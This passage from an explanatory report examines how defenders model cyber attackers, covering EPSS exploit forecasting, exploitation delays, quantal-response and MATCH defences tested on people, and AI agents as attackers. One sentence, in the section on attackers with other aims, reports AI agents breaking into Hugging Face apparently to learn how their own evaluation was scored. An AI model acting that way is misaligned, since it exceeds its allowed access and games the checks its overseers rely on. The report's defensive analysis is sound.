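Herley shows that as victims become rarer, the share of them that an attacker can profitably reach falls sharply. There may therefore be far fewer attacks than the number of vulnerable people or machines suggests. If AI handles the correspondence at $2 a reply, the plausible story becomes more profitable, making $80,000 against $59,000 for the implausible one, so fraudsters should switch to convincing stories.

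Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which e-mails succeed. Inexperienced fraudsters may copy a familiar format because it takes little effort, and most of them may fail.

### Learning from past attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a published flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes new scores every day. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version. Its 1,477 inputs include the software's maker, the flaw's age and CVSS ratings, words in its description, mentions on Twitter, and whether anyone has published exploit code. The model was trained on 6.4 million records of attempted attacks, successful or not, from intrusion detectors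 and honeypots.

Jacobs and colleagues measure a patching rule by its coverage, the share of attacked flaws that it selects, and its efficiency, the share of selected flaws that are later attacked. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* gives both measures for that version, released in 2025. The table compares EPSS with patching the most severe flaws first.

| Test | Rule | Share of flaws patched | Coverage | Efficiency |
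|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3 | CVSS score of 9.1 or more | 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| Version 3 | Highest EPSS scores | 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| Version 4 | CVSS score of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| Version 4 | Highest EPSS scores | 6% | about 75% | 47% |

Severity alone does badly because a high CVSS score doesn't mean that anyone will bother to exploit the flaw.

The fifth and current version of EPSS came out on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.025 and perfect ranking scores 1. Empirical Security helps build EPSS and sells support for it.

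Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, tested EPSS version 4 under harder conditions. They took flaws published between mid-March and December 2025 and looked up their scores 30 days after publication, leaving out those already in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. They then selected the top 5% by each method and checked which flaws joined the catalogue in the next 180 days. Of the 40 that did, 16 were in the EPSS selection and 5 were in the CVSS selection. For flaws published in the first quarter of 2026, the EPSS selection included 3 of the 11 that joined and the CVSS selection included 4.

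CVSS gives so many flaws the same score that it often can't rank them. In the 2025 test, 1,678 of the 1,919 flaws on the CVSS list came from a larger group tied at 9.8, and publication date decided which of that group made the list. With any other tie-break, the list would have included at most 9 of the 40, but in the 2026 test the choice of tie-break could have put CVSS either ahead of EPSS or behind it.

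Fewer than 1% of the flaws that EPSS selected in the 2025 test later joined CISA's catalogue, compared with the 47% efficiency that its developers report. The catalogue is much smaller than the developers' records of attempted attacks, and their test also includes flaws that attackers have used for years. If attackers keep using old exploits for as long as Allodi and colleagues found, last month's attacks are a good guide to next month's. It is much harder to predict which new flaw attackers will start exploiting.

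EPSS is also limited by what its sensors can detect. Jacobs and colleagues note that the sensors recognise only attacks for which someone has written a signature, and mostly monitor internet-connected systems. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) argues that these limits delay the scores and bias them towards flaws that sensors commonly detect.

### Forecasts that change what attackers do

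A public forecast of attacks can change which attacks happen. Suppose two new flaws appear, and each company has time to patch only one before attacks begin. The payoffs are the same as in the example of two servers with one scanner, so the first flaw is worth 6 to the attacker and the second is worth 2. If a forecast gives a 90% chance that attackers will use the first flaw, every company patches that one. Attackers then use the second flaw instead, so the forecast is wrong.

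In the Nash equilibrium of the scanner game, the attacker targets the first flaw with probability one third and the second with probability two thirds. This is the only forecast that stays correct when everyone acts on it. A published forecast can stay correct only if it matches such an equilibrium, since otherwise attackers or defenders would gain by changing their choices.

A forecast can stay accurate if few companies follow it. If some companies patch the first flaw and the rest patch neither, the first flaw remains the better target until two-thirds of companies have patched it. If attackers already have an exploit for the first flaw but must spend 1 to get one for the second, they switch only when five-sixths have patched. Real attackers would probably shift more gradually, as in quantal response, a model in which players choose better options more often but not always.

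Jacobs and colleagues noted in 2023 that attackers might switch to flaws with low EPSS scores, but knew of no evidence that they were doing so. They cite research that found the typical company fixed only about 15.5% of its open flaws a month, which leaves attackers little reason to switch. Attackers might also try to manipulate the scores, for example by posting misleading material on GitHub, but this is harder because EPSS draws on many sources.

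Project Glasswing shows how quickly people can change targets when defenders improve. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws and had no access to Mythos Preview. After the project launched, researchers who had worked only on its partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software.

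Mosk also compared the partners with Chinese technology firms, which could not get the model. The partners more than doubled their disclosures relative to these firms, and the share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the share fell largely because the partners disclosed more flaws. Those disclosures don't seem to have helped attackers. But if attackers moved to the Chinese firms' software, as the independent researchers moved to other companies' software, the comparison would make the partners look safer than they became.

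### How fast attacks now follow disclosure

Forecasts are most useful when defenders have time to act on them. The 2.3-year delay that Landolt cited for 2018 came from Zero Day Clock, whose *Independent Reproducibility Guide* gives a mean of 830 days and a median of 771 for that year. The median for 2025 is zero. The site covers only flaws that attackers are known to have used, about 1.5% of those published.

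The site also groups flaws by the year in their official identifier, which makes recent delays look shorter. As of the site's last check in May 2026, a flaw published in 2025 could have gone at most about 16 months before its first attack. Any 2025 flaws that attackers first use in 2028 will raise the 2025 median. The figures for early years may be too high, because CISA's catalogue began only in late 2021 and many older attacks have late dates or none.

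Jericho (2026) adds in *Zero Day Clock* that the site mixes up the first attack with the first available exploit, and treats the date of a flaw's official record as its disclosure date. The site counted 320 zero-days for 2024, while VulnDB, the commercial database Jericho works on, counted 89.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) instead groups flaws by when the company added them to its list of exploited flaws. Of the 495 it added in the first half of 2026, 30% were more than a year old. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) traced where exploitation dates come from in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*. For about two-thirds of the 3,756 flaws with such a date, that date was the day a catalogue listed the flaw, so the first attack may have come much earlier.

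| Source | Median delay | Start | End | Flaws counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Day Clock | 771 days for 2018, 0 for 2025 | Publication in the US national database | Earliest listing as exploited, or published exploit code for some older flaws | Exploited flaws, by year of identifier |
| VulnCheck | 120 days in 2025, 80 in early 2026 | Publication of the official record | Earliest evidence of exploitation | Flaws added to its list in that period |
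| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | 298 days | Earliest recorded disclosure | Earliest evidence of exploitation, usually a listing | 2,389 flaws exploited after disclosure, without bulk listings |

Attacks appear to be getting faster in VulnCheck's data, but by less than in Zero Day Clock's. The share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. Attackers exploited about 200 new flaws within a month of publication, in line with 2024 and 2025, although the number of published flaws had risen by 45% in six months. VulnCheck warns that evidence of attacks often surfaces much later.

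The work-averse model predicts a larger change if AI makes exploits cheaper to build. If the second exploit in the earlier example cost $50,000 instead of $500,000, the attacker would build it after about a week instead of three months. Attackers would also have less reason to stop at one exploit per version, which would make past attacks a less reliable guide to future ones.

*AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026), an assessment by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, concludes that AI has increased the speed and scale of attacks. Experts told GAO that defenders don't share enough data, which matters for any forecast that learns from records. GAO also describes an attacker with little skill who used commercial AI services and stolen passwords to break into devices in February 2026. EPSS scores only published flaws, so it can't predict such attacks or warn of zero-days before anyone publishes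 them.

Even for published flaws, the warning often comes too late. Of the 132 flaws in Martinuz and Ceravolo's 2025 data that joined CISA's catalogue within seven months of publication, 92 were already there by day 30, when the test began. According to VulnCheck, CISA now tells US agencies to patch some flaws within three days, based on evidence of attacks, how easily attackers can automate them, the damage they could do and whether the system is exposed to the internet.

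## When attackers do not behave as the model assumes

EPSS is trained on what attackers have done, whereas most of the games are used to predict what a rational attacker would do. Those predictions can fail if the attacker makes a mistake or wants something the model leaves out, if the defender has the payoffs wrong, or if the attack is not in the model.

The company with one scanner and two servers watches the records server 75% of the time and the mail server 25%. An intruder might attack the mail server after misjudging the odds and choosing the worse target, or to get a particular executive's e-mails. The company's payoffs might also be wrong, because old messages contain passwords it doesn't know about and the mail server is worth more to an intruder than it assumed. The company would see the same attack on the mail server in all three cases. The model also leaves out intruders who phone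 the help desk and persuade someone to reset a password.

### Attackers who make mistakes

Quantal response allows for attackers who usually, but not always, choose the better option. In its usual form, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to exp(λ × payoff), where λ measures how reliably the attacker picks the better option. If two options have payoffs of 2 and 1 and λ is 1, their weights are e² = 7.39 and e = 2.72, so the attacker picks the better one 73% of the time. If λ is 0, the attacker chooses at random. If λ is 5, the attacker picks the better option 99.3% of the time, and as λ rises further, the attacker's choices approach those of a rational attacker. Attackers in this model make a mistake less often when it would lose them more payoff.

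Mistakes matter most when the attacker is nearly indifferent between targets, and Stackelberg defences tend to create that situation. Under the 75–25 split, either server is worth 1.5 to the attacker. With the usual tie-breaking rule, the attacker chooses the records server and the company loses 2. But a quantal attacker picks each server half the time, whatever its λ, and the company loses 2.5. If λ is 10, the company can lower its loss to 2.28 by watching the records server 72.6% of the time.

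The formula gives each identical machine its own weight, which is awkward for software, where many machines are copies of one another. If a company replaces the option worth 1 with three identical servers, each worth 1, the chance that the attacker picks the option worth 2 falls from 73% to 48%. A real attacker would probably treat the copies as one choice.

λ also depends on the units. Multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten, so a λ from one experiment means little in a game with a different scale.

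### Experiments with people

*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) tested quantal response in an online game inspired by Los Angeles airport, in which three guards protected eight gates. Participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, saw the chance that each gate had a guard, the reward for opening an unguarded gate and the penalty for meeting a guard. They then chose one gate and earned a cent a point. The experiment used seven sets of payoffs with ten defences for each, and at least 80 people played each of the 70 combinations.

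One rival defence relied on prospect theory, a psychological theory that people overrate small probabilities, underrate large ones and feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. Another, COBRA, had done best in earlier experiments. The table compares the rivals with a defence designed for a quantal attacker with a λ of 0.55, a value the researchers had estimated from other people's choices. It counts differences significant at the 10% level.

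| Rival defence | What it assumes about the attacker | Quantal response did clearly better in |
|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg | Always picks the best target | 6 of 7 sets of payoffs |
| Minimax | Picks whatever is worst for the defender | 7 of 7 |
| Prospect theory | Misjudges risk in the ways described above | 7 of 7 |
| Prospect theory with small errors | Also settles for a slightly worse target | 4 of 7 |
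| COBRA | Misjudges the guards' odds and makes small errors | 5 of 7 |

Even rare mistakes by attackers matter. One gate offered a reward of only 1 and a penalty of 10, so two of the rival defences guarded it 5% of the time or less. About 10% of participants opened it anyway, and the defender lost 6 each time they found it unguarded. The minimax defence usually had the best worst-case result, but its average was lower because it ignored what people prefer.

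Attackers may also have seen too little of the defence to know how likely each target is to be guarded. Korzhyk and colleagues describe an experiment with such attackers, in which the best defence was based on the assumption that people lean towards thinking every target is equally well guarded, a tendency psychologists call anchoring.

Exploiting such a mistake is risky. Suppose the attacker's estimate of how often the scanner watches the records server lies halfway between the true figure and 50%. If the company watches that server 99% of the time, the attacker thinks the figure is 74.5% and still prefers the records server, so the company loses only 0.08. But an attacker who knows the true figure chooses the mail server, and the company loses 3.96.

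In *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Pita, John and colleagues tried to avoid modelling the attacker's mistakes. Their method, MATCH, limits the defender's extra loss from a mistake to β times the attacker's own loss from it. With a β of 1, the company watches the records server 70% of the time. An attacker who wrongly chooses the mail server loses 0.4, and the company loses an extra 0.4. A β of 0 gives the minimax strategy, and a very large β gives the Stackelberg strategy. In 8,823 games played by 363 people, MATCH did at least as well as quantal response in more than 90% of 104 sets of payoffs, even though the researchers had not tuned β.

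Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, answered with a better model of how people choose. They replaced the expected payoff in the quantal formula with a simple score:

−9.85 × chance of a guard + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty,

where the penalty is a negative number. Raising the chance of a guard by ten percentage points puts people off as much as cutting the reward by 2.7. For a gate with a reward of 5, a penalty of 5 and a guard 40% of the time, someone maximising the expected payoff would treat the same change as a cut of only 1.7.

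On 100 other sets of payoffs, the new model's predictions were statistically consistent with people's choices in 51%, compared with 8% for the original quantal formula. Using the new model still improved the defence. The next table compares MATCH with a defence that used the new model, on 22 sets of payoffs. The whole study covered 11,102 games and 547 people.

| Participants | Gates | Clearly better than MATCH | Clearly worse |
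|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 8 | 13 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Online workers | 24 | 8 | 3 |
| Online workers, after refitting the model | 24 | 11 | 1 |

The experts were 27 current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. The defence that assumes a rational attacker did worse against them than the new defence on all 22 sets of payoffs, and clearly worse on 19. Expertise made little difference to how reliably people chose. The experts' λ was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the online workers, so if one of two gates was worth 1 more than the other, the experts would choose it 71% of the time and the online workers 68%.

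These experiments are good evidence that people depart from perfect rationality, but they make the attacker's task unusually simple. Participants saw every payoff and probability on one screen and made a single choice. A real intruder has to discover the targets and the defences, and can spend weeks doing it. Nguyen and colleagues also chose sets of payoffs on which the defences differed either the most or by a fairly typical amount, so the results don't show how often the choice of model would matter in practice.

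### Poachers, and hackers in contests

Wildlife parks give researchers a long record of attacks by real opponents on a changing defence, which computer security rarely provides. Poachers watch where rangers patrol, and the rangers then adjust. Some of the researchers behind the airport games developed PAWS, which uses patrol records to forecast where poachers will set snares. In field tests in Uganda and Cambodia, rangers found more signs of poaching in areas PAWS had rated high-risk than in those it had rated low-risk.

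The forecasts that did well on these records came largely from general machine-learning methods, such as decision trees, rather than from the quantal formula alone. The field tests also measure how well the models predict poaching, not whether patrols deter it. Rangers find snares only where they look and miss some even there, so nobody knows how many poachers moved elsewhere.

The closest equivalent for computer intruders is ReSCIND, a programme of IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. Washington Technology's *IARPA makes awards in 4-year effort studying hacker psychology* (2024) reported its launch. Kimberly Ferguson-Walter, who led the experiments that set professional testers against decoys, manages the programme. In IARPA's *Using Psychology to ReSCIND Cyberattacks*, she describes the aim as making attackers waste time and effort, which delays attacks and exposes the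 people behind them sooner. For example, an intruder who has spent three hours on a decoy may keep going because of that time, although a rational attacker would ignore it.

The teams study such biases in capture-the-flag contests, in which people compete to break into practice systems. SRI, a research institute, has run contests at conferences, online and in a laboratory. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Leveraging human psychology to thwart cyber attacks*, the university's team plans to build models of attackers' thinking from contest data and use them to test defences on a simulated network. Contests are closer to real intrusions than choosing gates is, but contestants do not fear arrest and know that someone designed the system for them to attack.

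### Attackers with other aims

An attacker who chooses perfectly can still surprise a defender who has misjudged the attacker's goals. Qubic lost money on its campaign against Monero but may have wanted the publicity, and an attacker who bets against a currency can profit from an attack that loses money inside the system. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, seem mainly to have been trying to learn how their own evaluation was scored, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

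Deterrence is weakest when an attacker doesn't mind what the defender threatens. The company in the earlier example deters intruders by searching its server logs on a randomly chosen 21% of days. This works because exposure costs an intruder 40. An activist who plans to announce the break-in anyway loses nothing by exposure and can expect to gain 10 × 0.79 = 7.9 a day. The company then loses about 16 a day instead of the 0.21 it expected.

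Quantal response can hide a wrong assumption about what attackers want. If a company sees attacks on the mail server that its model rates as poor choices, it can fit a lower λ and conclude that attackers are careless. It would then spread its protection out, when it may need to put more of it on the mail server. More data can help distinguish carelessness from a different aim. Mistakes should scatter over many targets and become rarer as an attacker learns, whereas an attacker with another aim keeps returning to the same target.

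### What the models need to know

For their review of 80 papers, Collins and colleagues listed what a defender would have to know to use each model. Game theorists usually use an equilibrium to describe where players end up, without assuming that any player calculates it. A defender who wants advice has to calculate it in advance, and must know the whole game to do so. The table lists the main requirements and what Collins and colleagues think a defender can find out.

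| What most models require | What a defender can find out |
|---|---|
| Who the attackers are | Often unclear, since one attacker may use many internet addresses |
| Every action open to them | Published flaws, by scanning its own systems, but not zero-days |
| Their costs and gains | Some prices of exploits, but little about what attackers want |
| Its own costs and losses | Measurable, though most papers use numbers without units |
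| The current state of the system, in many models | Unreliable alerts and logs |

About three-quarters of the models have only two players. Bayesian games, which allow for uncertainty about the attacker, typically include only two possible sets of payoffs. No paper states everything its players must know.

An example from the review, which goes back to a 2003 paper by Tansu Alpcan and Tamer Başar, shows why not knowing the attacker's payoffs is a serious problem. An intrusion detector can raise an alarm at a cost of 1 or stay quiet. A missed attack costs the defender 5 and earns the attacker 5, and an attack that sets off an alarm costs the attacker 1. As in the log-search game, each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs. If the detector raises an alarm with probability *q*, the attacker is indifferent between attacking and not attacking when 5(1 − *q*) = *q*, so the detector should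 set *q* to 5/6. If a failed attack actually costs the attacker 20 instead of 1, *q* should be 1/5.

The defender needs to know the attacker's payoffs to choose between 83% and 20%, and measuring its own losses from false alarms won't help. Collins and colleagues also object that nothing in the example justifies treating a false alarm as a fifth as bad as a breach.

Some researchers see information sharing between companies about threats as the main case where the usual assumptions are reasonable, because the companies know who the other players are and what they can do. Each company still has to estimate what the others gain from sharing.

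Collins and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, the models are little used, but they did not survey practitioners. Their review suggests that, besides the shortage of information, use is low because most models give one answer for one set of numbers, with no method for updating it when the numbers change. They recommend models that include uncertainty about who is attacking, with what and why, and that take their inputs from existing standards such as CVSS.

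### What caution costs

Defenders can protect themselves against a wrong model in several ways. The simplest is the minimax strategy, which limits the expected loss whatever the attacker's motives. In a zero-sum game, this doesn't increase the defender's expected loss against a rational attacker, who would impose the same loss anyway. In other games, it can. The table compares four defences for the company with one scanner. The noisy attacker has a λ of 10, and the last column describes an intruder who reaches the records server by a method the scanner can't detect.

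| Defence | Time spent on records server | Loss: rational attacker | Loss: noisy attacker | Loss: attacker who wants only the mail | Loss: undetectable attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg | 75% | 2.00 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 8 |
| Quantal response | 72.6% | 2.19 | 2.28 | 2.90 | 8 |
| MATCH | 70% | 2.40 | 2.41 | 2.80 | 8 |
| Minimax | 66.7% | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 8 |

The company loses 0.67 more with minimax than with the Stackelberg defence if the attacker is rational, and 0.33 less if the attacker wants only the mail. The minimax guarantee also depends on the company knowing its own losses. If the company loses 10 instead of 4 when a mailbox is stolen, its loss under the minimax split in the table can reach 6.67.

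*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) compares the Stackelberg and quantal defences on simulated networks with eight real vulnerabilities, including Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The defender places decoys at random and the attacker picks one machine. On a network of 16 machines, the Stackelberg defence made five machines (three copies of one server and two gateways) equally attractive to the attacker. The model predicted a payoff of −76.92 for the defender, on the assumption that the attacker would choose whichever of these suited the defender best. Noisy attackers split their attacks among all five, and the actual payoff was about −77.4. A quantal defence designed for a λ of 2 got about −77.3.

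That is an improvement of less than 1%. The effect was much larger when the researchers used an older version of CVSS to set the payoffs. The Stackelberg defence had a predicted payoff of −63 but got about −80, while the quantal one got about −65.5, an improvement of about 18%. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's headline gains of 46% to 175%, which come from 25 variations of the game.

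The quantal defence also coped with attackers who didn't follow the quantal formula. Rahman and colleagues ran one fixed quantal defence against 18 simulated attackers. It did better than the Stackelberg defence against 12, about the same against two, and slightly worse against the other four, which concentrated on the single best target.

Planning for six values of λ, either by averaging over them or by guarding against the worst, gained only about another 0.1. This suggests that the exact value hardly matters within the range they tested, though that range may be too narrow. Rahman and colleagues cite typical values of 0.5 to 2 from experiments with people. Payoffs in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues ran from −10 to 10, whereas payoffs in the simulated networks reach about 100. If people's errors grow with the stakes, the equivalent values of λ in those networks would be about 0.05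 to 0.2, below any value in the comparison.

Bayesian defences, like the one for the company unsure of its mail server's value, tolerate wrong payoffs but depend on guessed probabilities. Each extra type of attacker makes the game harder to solve, and a type assigned zero probability has no effect on the defence.

Another option is to learn from attacks as they happen. Suppose the company keeps its defence fixed and sees 73 of 100 attacks hit one server and 27 hit the other. Under quantal response, λ times the difference in payoffs is ln(73/27), or about 1. A perfectly rational attacker would hit the same server every time, and the defender would learn only which one it preferred, so an attacker's mistakes help the defender to learn. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games: the Blessing of Bounded Rationality* (2022) develops this idea. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in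 Security Games* (2021) describes a related method for learning how attackers depart from rationality without assuming a formula in advance.

The defender has to suffer attacks before it can learn from them, as in the moving target defence that learns from its losses. Even 100 attacks leave the estimate uncertain, with a plausible range of roughly 0.55 to 1.45. Nguyen and colleagues needed 388 choices to refit their model to the game with 24 gates. A company that suffers a few serious break-ins a year would wait decades for that much data. The attackers may also change in the meantime, or behave misleadingly if they know the defender is learning.

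### Attacks missing from the list

The last column of the scanner table is the same in every row because all four defences divide the scanner's time between two servers, and none can respond to an attack that the scanner doesn't see. Such attacks can matter more than the choice of defence. If one attack in ten is undetectable and the rest come from the noisy attacker, the Stackelberg defence loses 3.05 on average instead of 2.5. Switching to the quantal defence reduces the average loss by about 0.2. Preventing the undetectable attack, for example by requiring a second proof of identity at login, reduces it by 0.55.

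Minimax, robust and Bayesian methods don't account for attacks missing from the model, because they take the worst case or the average over possibilities that somebody has written down. Collins and colleagues point out that a model can't consistently assume both a stealthy attacker and a complete list of that attacker's actions. They suggest considering several possible lists, such as different sets of flaws that the attacker might know. CyGym's zero-day simulations similarly give the defender only a range of possible exploits. A range is easier to get right than a list, but an attack can still fall outside it.

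Cryptographic proofs against a worst-case attacker cover the widest range of behaviour, because they hold for every use of the attacker's stated powers, including attacks that nobody has thought of. But they don't cover additional powers. If a proof assumes that the attacker sees only the messages, an attacker who also measures how long a computer takes to produce them may still recover the key.

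A defender who learns from play can add a new attack to the list only after someone has used it and the defender has recognised it. Until then, the defender depends on measures that work without identifying the attack, such as dividing up the network, keeping backups and restoring machines regularly.

### Language models as players

The experiments with gates measured human mistakes, but attackers increasingly delegate choices to AI agents. Zhu (2025), in *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*, argues that full rationality, perfect knowledge and fixed payoffs are increasingly unrealistic assumptions, and proposes games in which the players reason with language models. One is a Nash game, in which the players choose simultaneously, and the other is a Stackelberg game. The proposal is a theoretical framework, not an experiment.

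Horizon3.ai and Tracebit measured how often AI agents fall for decoys, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave agents advice based on a game's solution. None of them estimated a λ for a language model or checked whether two models playing each other settle at an equilibrium.

Language models should be easier to study than people in one way, because a company can run the model an attacker is likely to use, give it the same choice 1,000 times and count the results, which nobody can do with a criminal gang. If the model picks one server 73% of the time, the measured share will usually be within three percentage points of that. But the result holds only for one model and one set of instructions, and an attacker can change both in minutes. In the *Rouxii* comparison, instructions alone made agents far better at recognising honeypots.

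Running many copies also makes individual mistakes matter less. Suppose an attacker runs ten agents that choose independently, each picking the better server 73% of the time and the other 27%. There is a 96% chance that both servers come under attack, and the scanner can protect only one at a time. When both are attacked, the company loses 5 on average if it keeps to the 75–25 split, but only 4 if it watches the records server all the time.
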